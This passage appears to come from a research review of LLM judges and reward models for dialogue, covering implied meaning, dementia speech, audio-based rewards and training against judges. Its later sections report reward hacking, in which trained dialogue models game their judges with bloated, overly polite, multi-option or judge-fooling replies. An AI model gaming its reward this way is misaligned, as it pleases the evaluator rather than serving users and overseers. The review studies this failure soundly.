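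Models now understand everyday spoken hints about as well as people do, at least on older tests such as PragMega, which Hu and colleagues used in 2023 to compare language models with humans. In *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025) gave several models 520 multiple-choice questions from PragMega on irony, metaphor, indirect requests, polite untruths and remarks that break a conversational maxim. GPT-4o scored above the human average when its prompt included a summary of a theory of implied meaning, such as Grice's. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so low scores from earlier models are mainly of historical interest.

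Eo and Lim (2026), in *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning*, found much the same for spoken hints but not for wordless ones. They wrote 50 everyday situations, partly with GPT-4o's help. In one, A asks for help moving house and B replies that his legs hurt. OpenAI's o3 and a version of Llama with only 3 billion parameters each chose the right interpretation 96 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for people.

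Eo and Lim then replaced B's words with a silence (written as three dots), a facial expression (an emoji) or a movement (a description in brackets). The models' average accuracy was 67 per cent on movements, 51 per cent on facial expressions and 45 per cent on silence. Six students scored 93 per cent on movements and 91 per cent on silence. GPT-4o interpreted only 38 per cent of the silences correctly, though with 50 items this figure could easily be off by 13 points. Across the three kinds of response, the best model was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen at 76 per cent, slightly ahead of o3 at 73.

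These scores probably exaggerate how badly the models misread people. Eo and Lim examined the errors of three models, including GPT-4o. In more than half of them, the model had chosen a vague but accurate option, such as that A is asking a question and B is not responding. The model got the meaning wrong in only about 11 to 23 per cent of the errors, for instance by taking a silent refusal for consent. That would be roughly 7 to 14 per cent of all GPT-4o's answers on silence. A judge that has to say whether B agreed to help cannot choose a vague description, so it might do better than these scores suggest.

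The test was easier than real care in another respect, because the prompt told the models to assume that both people were engaged in the conversation, which implies that every silence is deliberate. Eo and Lim tested four models without this instruction, and all four did worse. A judge cannot safely assume that a silence is deliberate when the patient has dementia. After "two sugars", the woman's silence might be consent, a refusal or a lost train of thought. A judge cannot tell which from one transcript, though a caregiver who has known her for a year may be able to.

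Hints that also make sense literally may be especially easy to miss. *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (2025) attributes models' poor grasp of indirect requests to their reliance on literal meaning. Models tend to look for a deeper intention only when the literal reading is not good enough. "My sister's taking the dog" makes sense literally, so nothing in the sentence signals a further meaning. The same is true of many polite requests, which people phrase so that the listener can ignore them without embarrassment. How often speakers do this varies between cultures, but Eo and Lim tested only English and assumed that the gestures and silences they used mean much the same everywhere.

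People with suicidal thoughts often express them through metaphor and abstraction, but earlier tests relied mainly on predefined danger signals. *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) introduces a benchmark that tests whether models can recognise indirect expressions of suicidal thoughts and, separately, whether they can reply supportively. The models had serious difficulty with recognition. Of these results, this is the closest to the widower's case, though it comes from early 2025 and newer models may well do better. The benchmark also tests models that talk to the person at risk. A judge has a slightly easier task because it can see the therapist's reply. If she asks about suicide, her question points to the hidden meaning. The judge gets no such help when she congratulates him, which is the reply it is most important to catch.

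People often disagree about what a speaker means. In the first of three experiments in *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), Hota and Jokinen asked 51 people to sort 30 messages to a chatbot by what the writer wanted: information, guidance or a response to a feeling. "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing", for example, counts as a request for guidance. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.41. GPT-4o chose the most popular label for 26 of the 30 messages, GPT-4 for 22, and GPT-3.5 for 10, the number expected from guessing. On the median message, only 72 per cent of people chose the most popular label, so GPT-4o followed the majority more closely than a typical participant did. Hota and Jokinen wrote the messages to fit the three categories, and messages from real users would probably be harder to sort.

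### Scoring the reply

None of these results involves a judge scoring a reply, though it is reasonable to infer that a model that misreads silence will also misjudge replies to it. However, indirect speech evidently does not mislead every judge. In the dementia study, Song and colleagues' measuring judge agreed fairly well with caregivers and experts about replies to patients who often speak indirectly.

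*How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) comes closer to testing the scoring step. The study compared 14 models as speakers, which had to produce appropriate language, and as listeners, which had to judge it. One task used questions that contain a false assumption, such as "How old is the current king of France?" A good speaker points out that France has no king. The listener was given the question, a statement of the false assumption and a model's reply, and had to decide whether the reply accepted the assumption, rejected it or left the matter unclear. Human annotators had already labelled the replies.

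The prompt stated the hidden assumption, so the models did not have to infer it, and any mistakes came from scoring the reply. GPT-4o matched the human labels on 78 per cent of replies in one German dataset about political topics and 63 per cent in another. Llama 8B matched them on 43 to 44 per cent and Mistral 7B on 33 to 38 per cent. Random guessing among the three labels would match 33 per cent.

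GPT-4o seems to have misjudged bad replies much more often than good ones. If it was judging its own replies, as the design suggests, the published figures imply that it correctly labelled about 95 per cent of the good replies in the harder dataset, but only about 41 per cent of the bad ones. In some cases it may only have confused accepting the assumption with being unclear about it. Even so, a judge that misses most bad replies would do little to train a model out of giving them.

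Sieker and Zarrieß mainly find that many models are better at judging replies than at writing them. On the harder dataset, GPT-4o rejected the false assumption in only 38 per cent of its own replies, but was 63 per cent accurate as a judge. This is encouraging for LLM judges because it suggests that a model can supervise replies it could not reliably write.

Part of the gap, however, comes from guessing. In a second task, which tested logical deduction, the listener only had to mark a conclusion as true or false, while the speaker had to fill in a missing colour. Llama 8B scored 51 per cent as a listener and 3 per cent as a speaker, but a listener could score about 50 per cent by guessing. As listeners, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did no better than chance, at 47 and 41 per cent, while GPT-5 got everything right in both roles.

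The pattern even reversed for two of the newest models in a task that involved choosing between words such as "a" and "the" (people say "the sun" because there is only one). GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right word every time but misjudged 14 and 18 per cent of finished sentences. M-Prometheus, a dedicated judge, misjudged 20 per cent, and GPT-4.1 only 1 per cent. A developer therefore cannot choose a judge by how well it converses. Sieker and Zarrieß did not test implicature, and they caution that their results may not extend to it.

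A guessing game shows more directly how a judge's understanding can differ from people's. In *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), a speaker sees a number on a scale between two opposites, such as 75 between "hot" (0) and "cold" (100), and gives a clue, such as "early winter". A listener then guesses the number. The best models guess about as accurately as people, but their guesses vary less.

The researchers also used model listeners as judges, scoring clues by the listeners' guesses. Qwen3 32B produced clues in two ways. It either reasoned step by step and gave a clue, or produced 32 candidates and favoured those likely to lead a model listener to the number. The table gives the average distance between the guess and the true number, so lower is better.

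| Who guesses | Qwen's ordinary clues | Qwen's selected clues | People's clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 12.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.7 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| People | 14.2 | 11.6 | 9.0 |

Qwen's selected clues score clearly higher than people's clues when Qwen is guessing, but clearly lower when people are. Selecting clues to suit a model listener raised Qwen's guessing score by 5.5 points but people's by only 2.6, so about half of the gain did not carry over to people. The comparison somewhat favours people's clues, because the researchers had used human guesses to pick the best of them. But the clues were only a few words long and were optimised only by choosing among 32 candidates, which is much weaker optimisation than training against a judge.

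The other two experiments by Hota and Jokinen suggest a remedy, though people, not LLM judges, did the scoring. In the second experiment, several models replied to the 30 messages with or without a short note in the prompt about the kind of intention behind each message. The 84 participants rated the replies on five-point scales and scored those written with the note higher for both relevance and quality. The gains were modest, at about 0.25 points for relevance and 0.4 for quality on requests for guidance, and were too small to be statistically reliable on requests for information.

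In the third experiment, 29 new participants saw pairs of replies side by side and preferred the one written with the note 68 per cent of the time. Hota and Jokinen had chosen the ten pairs from those whose ratings differed most in the second experiment, so the figure is weak evidence about replies in general.

If stating the speaker's intention helps a model write a reply, it may also help a judge score one. A developer who writes the training scenarios could tell the judge what the patient means, much as the better medical judges in the previous section were given the diagnosis in their prompts. The judge would then not miss the meaning, and it would have some of the context it lacked. But GPT-4o had trouble with false assumptions even though its prompt spelled them out, which suggests that this information would not fix the scoring itself.

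### Do Grice's maxims make a better judge?

Including a theory of conversation in the prompt can improve a model's understanding. In tests by Sato and colleagues, a summary of Grice's theory raised accuracy by 3.2 to 9.6 points over the better of two ordinary prompts, with the largest gains on irony. Only naming a theory raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points in larger models. General advice to reason step by step is less reliable. When Eo and Lim tried it on wordless replies, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by more than 30 points, while worked examples helped the larger models.

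*AMULET* (Ramnath, Mudgil and colleagues, 2025) tests whether similar ideas help a judge to score replies. The judge reads a conversation between a person and an assistant and picks the better of two final replies. In one version of the prompt, the judge first labels the dialogue acts in each turn, meaning what the turn does. For example, "Okay, thanks. Which forms do I need?" accepts the last answer, thanks the assistant and asks a question. In another version, the judge decides which reply better satisfies each of twelve maxims. Other researchers had developed these from Grice's four and added principles for AI assistants, such as being open about their limits.

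GPT-4o judged every pair twice, with the order of the replies swapped the second time, and Ramnath and colleagues counted a judgement as correct only if it chose the preferred reply both times. They also combined the methods into a jury. If the dialogue-act judge chose a different reply when the order changed, the maxim judge decided, and if that judge's choice also changed, an ordinary judge decided. The table shows the percentage of correct choices in conversations with at least four human turns.

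| Judge | Anthropic helpfulness data (test set) | WildFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge that explains its choice | 55.9 | 75.0 | 75.9 |
| Dialogue acts | 59.8 | 72.7 | 76.9 |
| Maxims | 49.8 | 62.2 | 69.9 |
| Jury of all three | 64.1 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| Trained reward model (INF-ORM) | 68.7 | 84.1 | 77.7 |

Dialogue acts alone helped on two datasets and hurt on one, and maxims alone hurt on all three. The jury beat the ordinary judge by 4.6 to 8.2 points, but much of that gain may come from how the scoring treats ties. A judge that contradicts itself gets no credit, so any method of forcing a decision, even choosing at random, will raise accuracy.

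Ramnath and colleagues report the ties for both dialogue acts and the full jury, so we can check this for the step between them. On the Anthropic data, the jury broke ties left by the dialogue-act judge in 10.9 per cent of all cases, getting 4.3 per cent right and 6.6 per cent wrong, which is worse than guessing at random. If we give each method half a point for every remaining tie, the jury is about 1 point worse than dialogue acts alone on the Anthropic data, 2 points better on WildFeedback and 1 point better on Nectar. The maxims and the extra judge therefore add very little beyond forcing a decision. Results also varied with the model. With Qwen2.5 32B as the judge, dialogue acts lowered accuracy on the Anthropic data from 55.0 to 51.1 per cent.

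These datasets contain general conversations with assistants, in which people mostly say what they want. Grice used maxims to explain how people convey meaning when they appear to break them, but Amulet uses them as standards that a good reply should meet. This could do more harm in care, where tactful replies often leave something out. When the caregiver tells the woman with dementia that her husband took good care of her, he says less than he knows, and a judge that rewards full and open answers might prefer a reply telling her that her husband is dead.

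## Can a judge score fragmented, hesitant or overlapping speech?

Fragmented speech poses a different problem from indirect speech because, if a judge receives only a transcript, the transcript may leave out words, silences or interruptions the judge needs.

Speech reaches a judge in fragments for at least four reasons. A speaker with dementia may be unable to find a word or finish a sentence. Healthy speakers also hesitate, repeat themselves and start again, which linguists call disfluency. Speech-recognition software makes transcription mistakes. People also interrupt and talk over each other, though a transcript usually prints their turns one after another.

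Suppose the woman with dementia from the first section wants to tell her caregiver, "I don't want the white ones until I've had my tea." The table shows what a text judge might receive in each case.

| Cause | What the judge receives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired speech | "I don't want the... the... tea." | The words she could not find |
| Ordinary disfluency | "I don't want the white ones until I've had my tea." | An "um", a false start and a pause, which the transcriber tidied away |
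| Recognition error | "I want the white ones. I've had my tea." | "Don't" and "until", which turns a refusal into a request |
| Interruption | "I don't want the white ones." | The end of her sentence, and the fact that the caregiver cut her off |

The recognition error does the most harm here because it makes handing her the tablets look like the right reply. A better recogniser would prevent that error, and a transcript with exact times would show the interruption, but neither would supply the words she never said. Recognition errors do not arise in text-only training with simulated patients, because a model writes out the patients' hesitations.

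Most research on impaired speech scores the impaired speaker, usually to detect dementia, whereas a dialogue reward has to score the person who replies. Both tasks depend on getting the speaker's words right, so the dementia studies are useful evidence about that step, but they do not test whether a judge can recognise a good reply.

### Scoring the impaired speaker

Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls and Limits in Automatic Dementia Assessment*, automated the spoken parts of the Syndrom-Kurz-Test, a short German test of memory and attention. Patients name and recall objects, read out numbers and letters, and count symbols. The researchers transcribed recordings of 158 patients at a Nuremberg memory clinic with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. A program with fixed rules, not an LLM judge, then counted the objects each patient left out in the memory tasks and noted when the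 patient said the last correct word in the timed tasks.

Across all patients and tasks, the automatic scores correlated at 0.77 with the scores experts gave in person. The table separates the patients by diagnosis and adds the results from manual transcripts.

| Patients | Number | Manual transcripts | Automatic transcripts | Automatic, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impairment | 68 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
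| Mild impairment | 44 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Dementia | 46 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Everyone | 158 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

The overall figure is misleading because the program did best on the patients whose condition is easiest to detect. An early screening test has to separate healthy people from those with mild impairment, and the automatic scores were least accurate for healthy people.

One reason is that severely impaired people say less, so the recogniser has fewer words to get wrong. Suppose Whisper recognises 70 per cent of the objects people name. A healthy patient who recalls ten of twelve objects gets credit for about seven, an error of three. A patient who recalls two gets credit for 1.4 on average, an error of 0.6, and a patient who says nothing gets the right score. Braun and colleagues think this is why the automatic scores were closer to the experts' on delayed recall (0.95)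 than on immediate recall (0.84), since people remember fewer objects after a delay.

The program's rules also favoured severely impaired patients. If it found no valid number or letter in certain timed tasks, it counted this as no response and recorded the maximum of 60 seconds. These patients often took the full 60 seconds anyway, so the program could score them correctly even when speech recognition had failed completely.

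Healthy patients, by contrast, read out sequences such as ABBABA so quickly in one task that Whisper produced long repetitions that nobody had said. The correlation for this group was 0.18 with Whisper's transcripts, compared with 0.58 with manual ones.

Healthy people's scores are probably also closer together, which lowers the correlation, as it did with the medical scores. This narrow spread cannot explain the gap between manual and automatic transcripts, because both columns cover the same people and the same expert scores. Automatic transcription lowered the correlation by 0.19 in the healthy group and by only 0.04 to 0.05 in the other two groups.

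The researchers repaired most of that loss. For the letters, they switched to an older type of recogniser and restricted its output, which raised the healthy group's correlation from 0.18 to 0.91. For symbol counting, they used the time of the last word of any kind. They also had an LLM, Qwen2.5-32B, remove objects that patients had mentioned only to deny seeing them, but the correlation on that task stayed at 0.73. Three patients had pointed at the objects instead of naming them, which would not appear in any transcript.

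Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to correct the rule-based scores in a later study of the same 158 people, *Mitigating Scoring Errors and Compensating for Nonverbal Subtests in Speech-Based Dementia Assessment*. The model received the rule-based score and Whisper's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the sound inside the recogniser. The table shows correlations with the experts' scores for the larger version of Whisper, using embeddings from the part that processes sound.

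| Task | Rules only | Embeddings only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting symbols | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Reading letters | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Immediate recall | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| Delayed recall | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The embeddings helped most with counting, where the average error fell from 8.1 to 3.7 seconds. Some patients count silently, and Whisper transcribes the silence as words they never said. In recall tasks, where the score depends on which words the patient said, the embeddings were a poor substitute for the transcript. These correlations again pool all participants, so they don't show how much scoring improved for the healthy group.

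### LLM judges of impaired speech

In *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description*, Xu, Kadambi and colleagues (2026) used LLM judges to assess transcripts of people describing a drawing in which a boy steals biscuits while a kitchen sink overflows. The judges rated each transcript from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe) on seven aspects, such as clear use of pronouns and whether events followed logically. To preserve some of the timing, the researchers marked silences in the text as short (1 to 3 seconds), medium (3 to 5) or long (over 5).

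The best judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. A classifier using its seven ratings separated people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with 85 per cent accuracy on manual transcripts and 84 per cent on automatic ones. Braun and colleagues used only word counts and age and reached up to 73 per cent on data from the same benchmark. Half of the people in the benchmark have the disease, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Much of the judge's apparent understanding of impaired speech may therefore come from simpler clues.

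Automatic transcripts barely changed accuracy, but they did shift the ratings. In the larger collection from which the benchmark comes, they made Claude's average ratings more severe on all seven aspects, by an average of 0.19 points for healthy speakers and 0.13 for impaired ones. Claude probably mistook some of the speech recogniser's errors for the speaker's. A classifier can adjust to such a shift because it learns its decision threshold, but a reward with fixed points for each criterion cannot.

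Claude also confused ordinary speech with impairment. Eight speech-language pathologists reviewed its ratings and explanations for ten descriptions, and their agreement with Claude averaged 3.99 out of 5. They could see the diagnosis and Claude's reasons, which makes agreement easier than rating independently. Even so, some objected that Claude treated "outta", "hafta" and clipped sentences as symptoms. It also marked people down for not mentioning what the characters were thinking, although they hadn't been asked to.

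In dialogue, a judge that makes the same mistake could reward the wrong reply. If it takes a woman's "hafta go, tea's on" for confusion, it may prefer a caregiver who slowly explains where she is over one who answers her normally.

Transcription errors are also especially damaging in short replies. In the 2026 study by Braun and colleagues, Whisper's word error rate was 18.7 per cent on number reading, the task it transcribed best. If each word goes wrong independently at that rate, a six-word reply is transcribed correctly only 29 per cent of the time (0.813⁶). The clinic's patients wore masks and some had strong dialects, so Whisper should do better on a clear recording of ordinary conversation. But a mistake in a six-word refusal is harder to spot than one in a long speech, where the surrounding words often reveal it.

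### Scoring the reply from text

Judges can misjudge replies even when the transcript is flawless. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) introduces UPHELD, a collection of conversations by professional scriptwriters on everyday tasks such as cancelling a subscription or choosing a degree subject. The conversations average about 11 turns. At each turn, a model wrote its own version of the next line, and five people rated how similar it was to the scriptwriter's version in content and style, and whether it was a reasonable way to continue.

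LLM judges' scores correlated only weakly with people's ratings, at 0.23 to 0.40 for content and 0.15 to 0.35 for style. Asking a yes-or-no judge for an explanation lowered its correlation on content from 0.40 to 0.23. A simple embedding-based measure of how similar the two lines were in meaning reached 0.58 on content.

That comparison is probably unfair. Subasic and colleagues describe the judges as reference-free, which normally means that they score a line without seeing the scriptwriter's version. People, however, rated content and style by similarity to that version. A good reply can differ from the scriptwriter's, so the low correlations don't prove that the judges failed to recognise good replies.

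The human ratings were also noisy, with an average kappa of 0.33. A yes-or-no judge matched the human rating in 93 per cent of cases where all five people agreed, which were about a quarter of the total. It matched the most common rating in 80 per cent of cases where three or four agreed, and in about 76 per cent where only two did.

Combining several measures into a trained score gave better results on UPHELD, with a correlation of up to 0.63 for content. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, the same combination fell to 0.23, while a simpler one stayed at 0.50. UPHELD does not test fragmented speech, since professionals wrote and proofread every line, but it shows that judging would still be hard without the fragments.

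### Scoring the reply from sound

Some newer reward models take a conversation's audio as input. In *SDiaReward*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built one from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts both sound and text. They trained it on about 11,600 pairs of conversations to score the preferred one in each pair higher.

Most of the pairs compared a recording of people talking with a synthetic reading of the same words, and the human recording was always preferred. The recordings were spontaneous conversations from YouTube, acted television scenes and scripted studio dialogues. The other pairs tested whether the words suited speech. An LLM wrote a formal dialogue, then rewrote it with fillers, fragments and phrases such as "you know", and the same synthetic voices read both versions. The informal version was always preferred.

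The table shows how often each judge chose the preferred version on a separate benchmark.

| Judge | Human over synthetic speech | Spoken over written style |
|---|---|---|
| SDiaReward (7 billion parameters) | 96.6% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 51.1% | 98.0% |
| Text pipeline (speech analysis, Whisper and GPT-4o) | 55.4% | 75.2% |

The general-purpose models recognised spoken style almost perfectly, but GPT-4o Audio was no better than chance at telling human voices from synthetic ones. The pipeline that first converted speech to text did worse than GPT-4o Audio on style, possibly in part because speech recognisers often leave out fillers. SDiaReward scored 100 per cent on spontaneous human recordings and about 92 per cent on both acted and scripted ones.

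These results are less relevant to a dialogue reward than they look. Three people rated each of 20 randomly chosen pairs and agreed with the choice labelled correct only 76.7 per cent of the time. SDiaReward therefore follows the labels more closely than listeners do, probably because it has learned to recognise human recordings whether or not people prefer them. It still identified human speech 91 to 98 per cent of the time against three synthesisers absent from its training, so it does not depend on the quirks of one voice. When a spoken policy is being trained, however, all its replies are synthetic, so the reward model would have to rank synthetic replies against each other. This benchmark tests that only through the style pairs.

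One weakness of the style pairs is that an LLM invented the "spontaneous" speech. A reply that includes "um" and breaks off mid-sentence may sound natural to a friend, but a person with dementia could find it harder to follow.

### Judging when to speak

*Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that judges timing in conversations where both sides can speak at once. The model receives each speaker on a separate audio track. The paper defines a pause as silence within one person's turn, a gap as silence between the two speakers' turns, and an overlap as both speaking together. Errors include replying too early (usually after mistaking a pause for the end of a turn), falling silent because the listener said "uh-huh", leaving too long a gap, and continuing to talk when the other person clearly wants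 to interrupt.

The model writes one analysis of the content and another of the timing, then gives a single score of 1 if both are acceptable and 0 otherwise. It was trained first to detect who was speaking and when, then to imitate written analyses by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the final stage, GRPO rewarded it for using the correct format and giving the correct score. The training data were 6,361 synthetic conversations and only 389 real ones.

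Those few real recordings made a large difference. The table gives the percentage of conversations that each judge scored correctly.

| Test conversations | Number | Dual-axis model | Trained without real recordings | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 273 | 98.5 | 97.5 | 56.0 |
| Between people | 53 | 86.8 | 83.0 | 92.5 |
| Between a person and a machine | 44 | 77.3 | 56.8 | 68.2 |

Without real recordings, accuracy on conversations between a person and a machine fell from 77.3 to 56.8 per cent, close to what guessing would achieve. A developer who tested only on synthetic conversations would have seen a drop of one point. However, the sample is only 44 conversations. The fall represents nine of them, and the full model's lead over GPT-4o represents four.

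GPT-4o looks better on the 53 conversations between people, but the published scores imply that only three to five of them had a fault, and that GPT-4o caught one of these and the dual-axis model three. A judge that passed every conversation would have been right at least 90 per cent of the time, which is more often than the dual-axis model was.

This is the most relevant of these studies for scoring replies, because the model scores how the system responded, partly by its timing. However, Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to train a dialogue system with it, and Lu and colleagues leave the same step to future work. The single score could also slow training, because if every reply in a GRPO group interrupted the speaker, they would all score 0, however much their words differed. Chen and colleagues suggest that separate scores for content and timing could solve this.

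### What sound restores, and what it leaves open

With a recording, a judge could detect that the woman stopped for four seconds after "I don't want the", that her voice rose, and that the caregiver started speaking before she had finished. Each of these could change the score of the caregiver's reply. Pause markers like those of Xu and colleagues restore some of the timing with little effort, but they don't capture tone or overlap.

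Even with audio, a judge cannot be sure whether a speaker had finished before a silence. Chen and colleagues call a silence a pause if the same person speaks next and a gap if the other person does. If a woman would have resumed her sentence after four seconds but her caregiver replies after three, the silence counts as a gap. Unless she starts again while he is talking, the recording contains no overlap to show that he cut her off, and the judge can only guess from how unfinished her words sounded.

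The right waiting time also depends on the speaker. Seven fluent English speakers recorded the conversations with machines, and a gap that feels awkward to them may be the time a woman with dementia needs to find a word. A judge that learned its timing from fluent speakers could mark down her caregiver for waiting and reward him for interrupting. To correct this, someone would have to collect recordings of impaired speakers and have people who know them label the replies, including whether the caregiver waited long enough.

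## What happens when a dialogue model is trained to please the judge?

A judge that compares finished models fairly well can still fail as a reward because, as the first section noted, training makes whatever it overrates more common. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score *J* as the sum of three parts:

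$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

Here *r*_true is the reply's real quality, *B* is the judge's consistent bias towards features such as length or flattery, and ε is random noise. Noise raises some scores and lowers others, so it mostly cancels out over thousands of replies. Bias doesn't cancel out because it favours the same features every time. Reward hacking means that average *B* rises while average *r*_true stays level or falls.

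Even a rare bias can spread a long way. Let β be the weight of GRPO's penalty for moving away from the original model. If one type of reply earns Δ more reward than all the others, the policy that best balances reward and penalty satisfies

$$\text{odds}_{\text{after}} = \text{odds}_{\text{before}} \times e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

Suppose a judge scores replies from 0 to 1 and errs only on the 1 reply in 100 that repeats the patient's words and thanks her at length. It overrates these replies by 0.5, so its average error on ordinary replies is 0.005. If all the replies are equally good and β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the effusive replies by about 148, and their share grows from 1 to 60 per cent. If β is 0.05, their share exceeds 99 per cent. Real training may stop well short of this optimum, but a low average error on ordinary conversations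 guarantees little about how the trained model will behave.

### Training a model to reply like a person

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to predict what a person would say next in DailyDialog, a collection of about 13,000 written conversations about everyday life. For each of 76,052 training examples, the model wrote 16 candidate replies, and GRPO reinforced the ones that scored best. One version of the model wrote out its reasoning before replying, and another replied directly.

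The judge compared each candidate with the person's real reply. It scored how similar the two were in meaning and whether the candidate contained all the relevant information in the real reply. Each score ran from 0 to 1, so the highest possible reward was 2.

Gandhi and colleagues had first tested possible judges on 50 samples that people had rated. The strongest, Claude Opus 4.5, correlated with the human ratings at above 0.5 for meaning and completeness, but at only 0.34 for the speaker's intention and 0.35 for style, so the researchers dropped intention and style as criteria. Claude was too expensive to call throughout training, and its rate limits were too strict. They instead used Qwen2.5-3B, the same small model as the policy, because its scores correlated with Claude's at more than 0.5 on 100 samples.

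A measured correlation of 0.5 on 50 samples is weak support for a training judge, and is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.68. If Qwen correlates with Claude at 0.5 and Claude correlates with people at 0.5, Qwen's correlation with people could be anything from −0.5 to 1. It would be 0.25 if Qwen agreed with people only to the extent that both agreed with Claude. The samples also could not include replies that the policy had not yet learned to produce.

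| Training | Judge's final score (out of 2) | Mean log-probability of the real reply | Win rate against the real reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge, direct replies | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, with reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitation of real replies | – | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood, with reasoning | – | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose steadily during training, while the policy became worse at predicting people's real replies. Log-probability measures how likely those replies were under the model, and values closer to zero are better. If the reported values are averages per token (a word or part of a word), the untrained model gave each token of the real reply a typical probability of about 1 in 35. After training against the judge with reasoning, this fell to about 1 in 27,000.

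Low log-probability alone does not show that a model replies badly, because a model that always gave the same excellent reply would also assign a low probability to the various things people say. The human comparison is stronger evidence. Two annotators compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, without knowing which were which, and chose the more appropriate reply in each pair. A model that replied as well as people would win about half the time, but neither judge-trained model won any comparisons.

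The judge-trained models wrote very long and overly polite replies, confirmed details nobody had questioned, asked needless questions and repeated recent turns word for word. Some used brackets to fit several alternative replies into one. Gandhi and colleagues blocked some of these habits with filters and a reward based on length, but the models developed others.

The criteria are part of the problem. The completeness score has no penalty for extra material, and a long reply with several alternatives is more likely to contain what the person said, so even a perfect judge of completeness would reward it. Such replies should have scored lower on meaning, so the small judge probably failed on that criterion.

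Gandhi and colleagues also trained the model without a judge. The simplest way is to raise the probability of the real reply directly, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. To include reasoning, they treated it as a hidden step *z* between the conversation *x* and the real reply *y*, and maximised a lower bound on the log-probability:

$$\log p(y \mid x) \geq \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\left[\log p(y \mid x, z)\right]$$

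The policy writes reasoning, and the reward is the log-probability that the model then gives to the real reply. Hedging across several replies does not help, because probabilities must add up to 1 and each reply would get less. Both methods clearly beat the untrained model in the human comparison. They differed by five judgements out of 200, which is too small a difference to show that reasoning helped.

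This approach needs real replies worth imitating. A caregiver model, for example, would need transcripts of skilled caregivers, and it would learn what they usually say but not whether those replies calmed the patient. Rewards computed from a booking record or a patient's condition address that gap.

### Judges that test well and train badly

Test accuracy can rank judges in the wrong order. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter companion chatbot to sound human and show empathy. The first goal required a judge that could tell human replies from machine ones, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were right only 42 to 51 per cent of the time. When the researchers used a general-purpose model as the reward, the scores it gave kept rising while the chatbot produced strange replies that fooled it.

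Zhang and colleagues then trained two judges, one that saw only the reply and one that also saw the preceding conversation. The reply-only judge was slightly more accurate on ordinary test cases (90.8 per cent compared with 89.5) and far more accurate on a set of machine replies that had fooled earlier judges (90.6 per cent compared with 31.3). But when they used it to train a dialogue model, the model learned to sound natural and ignored the logic of the conversation, so only the judge that saw the context was usable for training.

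If the widower from an earlier section says that his sister is taking the dog, the chatbot might answer, "Haha, lucky you, mine sheds everywhere." That sounds human, and a judge that never sees his remark has no basis for marking it down. The tests probably contained few replies like this, since people and untrained models usually respond to what someone has just said. The harder test set came from attacks on other judges, so it revealed little about this judge's weakness.

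The empathy reward failed in a similar way. WorldPM, a trained reward model, chose the better reply in 98.0 per cent of test pairs, compared with 93.3 per cent for Zhang and colleagues' own empathy judge, which writes out its reasoning. On replies from an unfamiliar model, WorldPM scored 78.3 per cent and the other judge 69.0. In training, however, WorldPM drove the policy's replies to the maximum length within a few steps, while the other judge's reward rose steadily without making replies balloon in this way. The better replies in WorldPM's training data were usually longer, and it had apparently learned to reward length. Comparing each reply with a fixed reference answer delayed the problem from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000, but did not prevent it.

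A result from outside dialogue suggests that the judge's small size was not the only problem in the DailyDialog study. *ALFWorld* is a text game where an agent does household tasks, such as putting a knife on a side table. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model to predict what the game will show after each action, and testing how many tasks it can then complete. One reward used embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) to compare the prediction with what happened, and another used a judge with 235 billion parameters.

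| Reward for predictions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No training | 13.0% |
| Embedding similarity | 32.6% |
| Judge, yes or no | 14.5% |
| Judge, graded from 0 to 1 | 3.6% |

The judge was more than 30 times the size of the policy and could see the correct answer, but training on its graded scores made the policy worse. The study attributes this partly to the judge rewarding predictions that exploited its scoring. Human annotators confirmed that the embedding-trained model's predictions had improved, but they did not examine the judge-trained models, so we cannot tell how much of the decline came from this exploitation and how much from noisy scores. On a customer-service benchmark with a stronger policy, training against the judge made little difference.

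### Which weakness does training exploit first?

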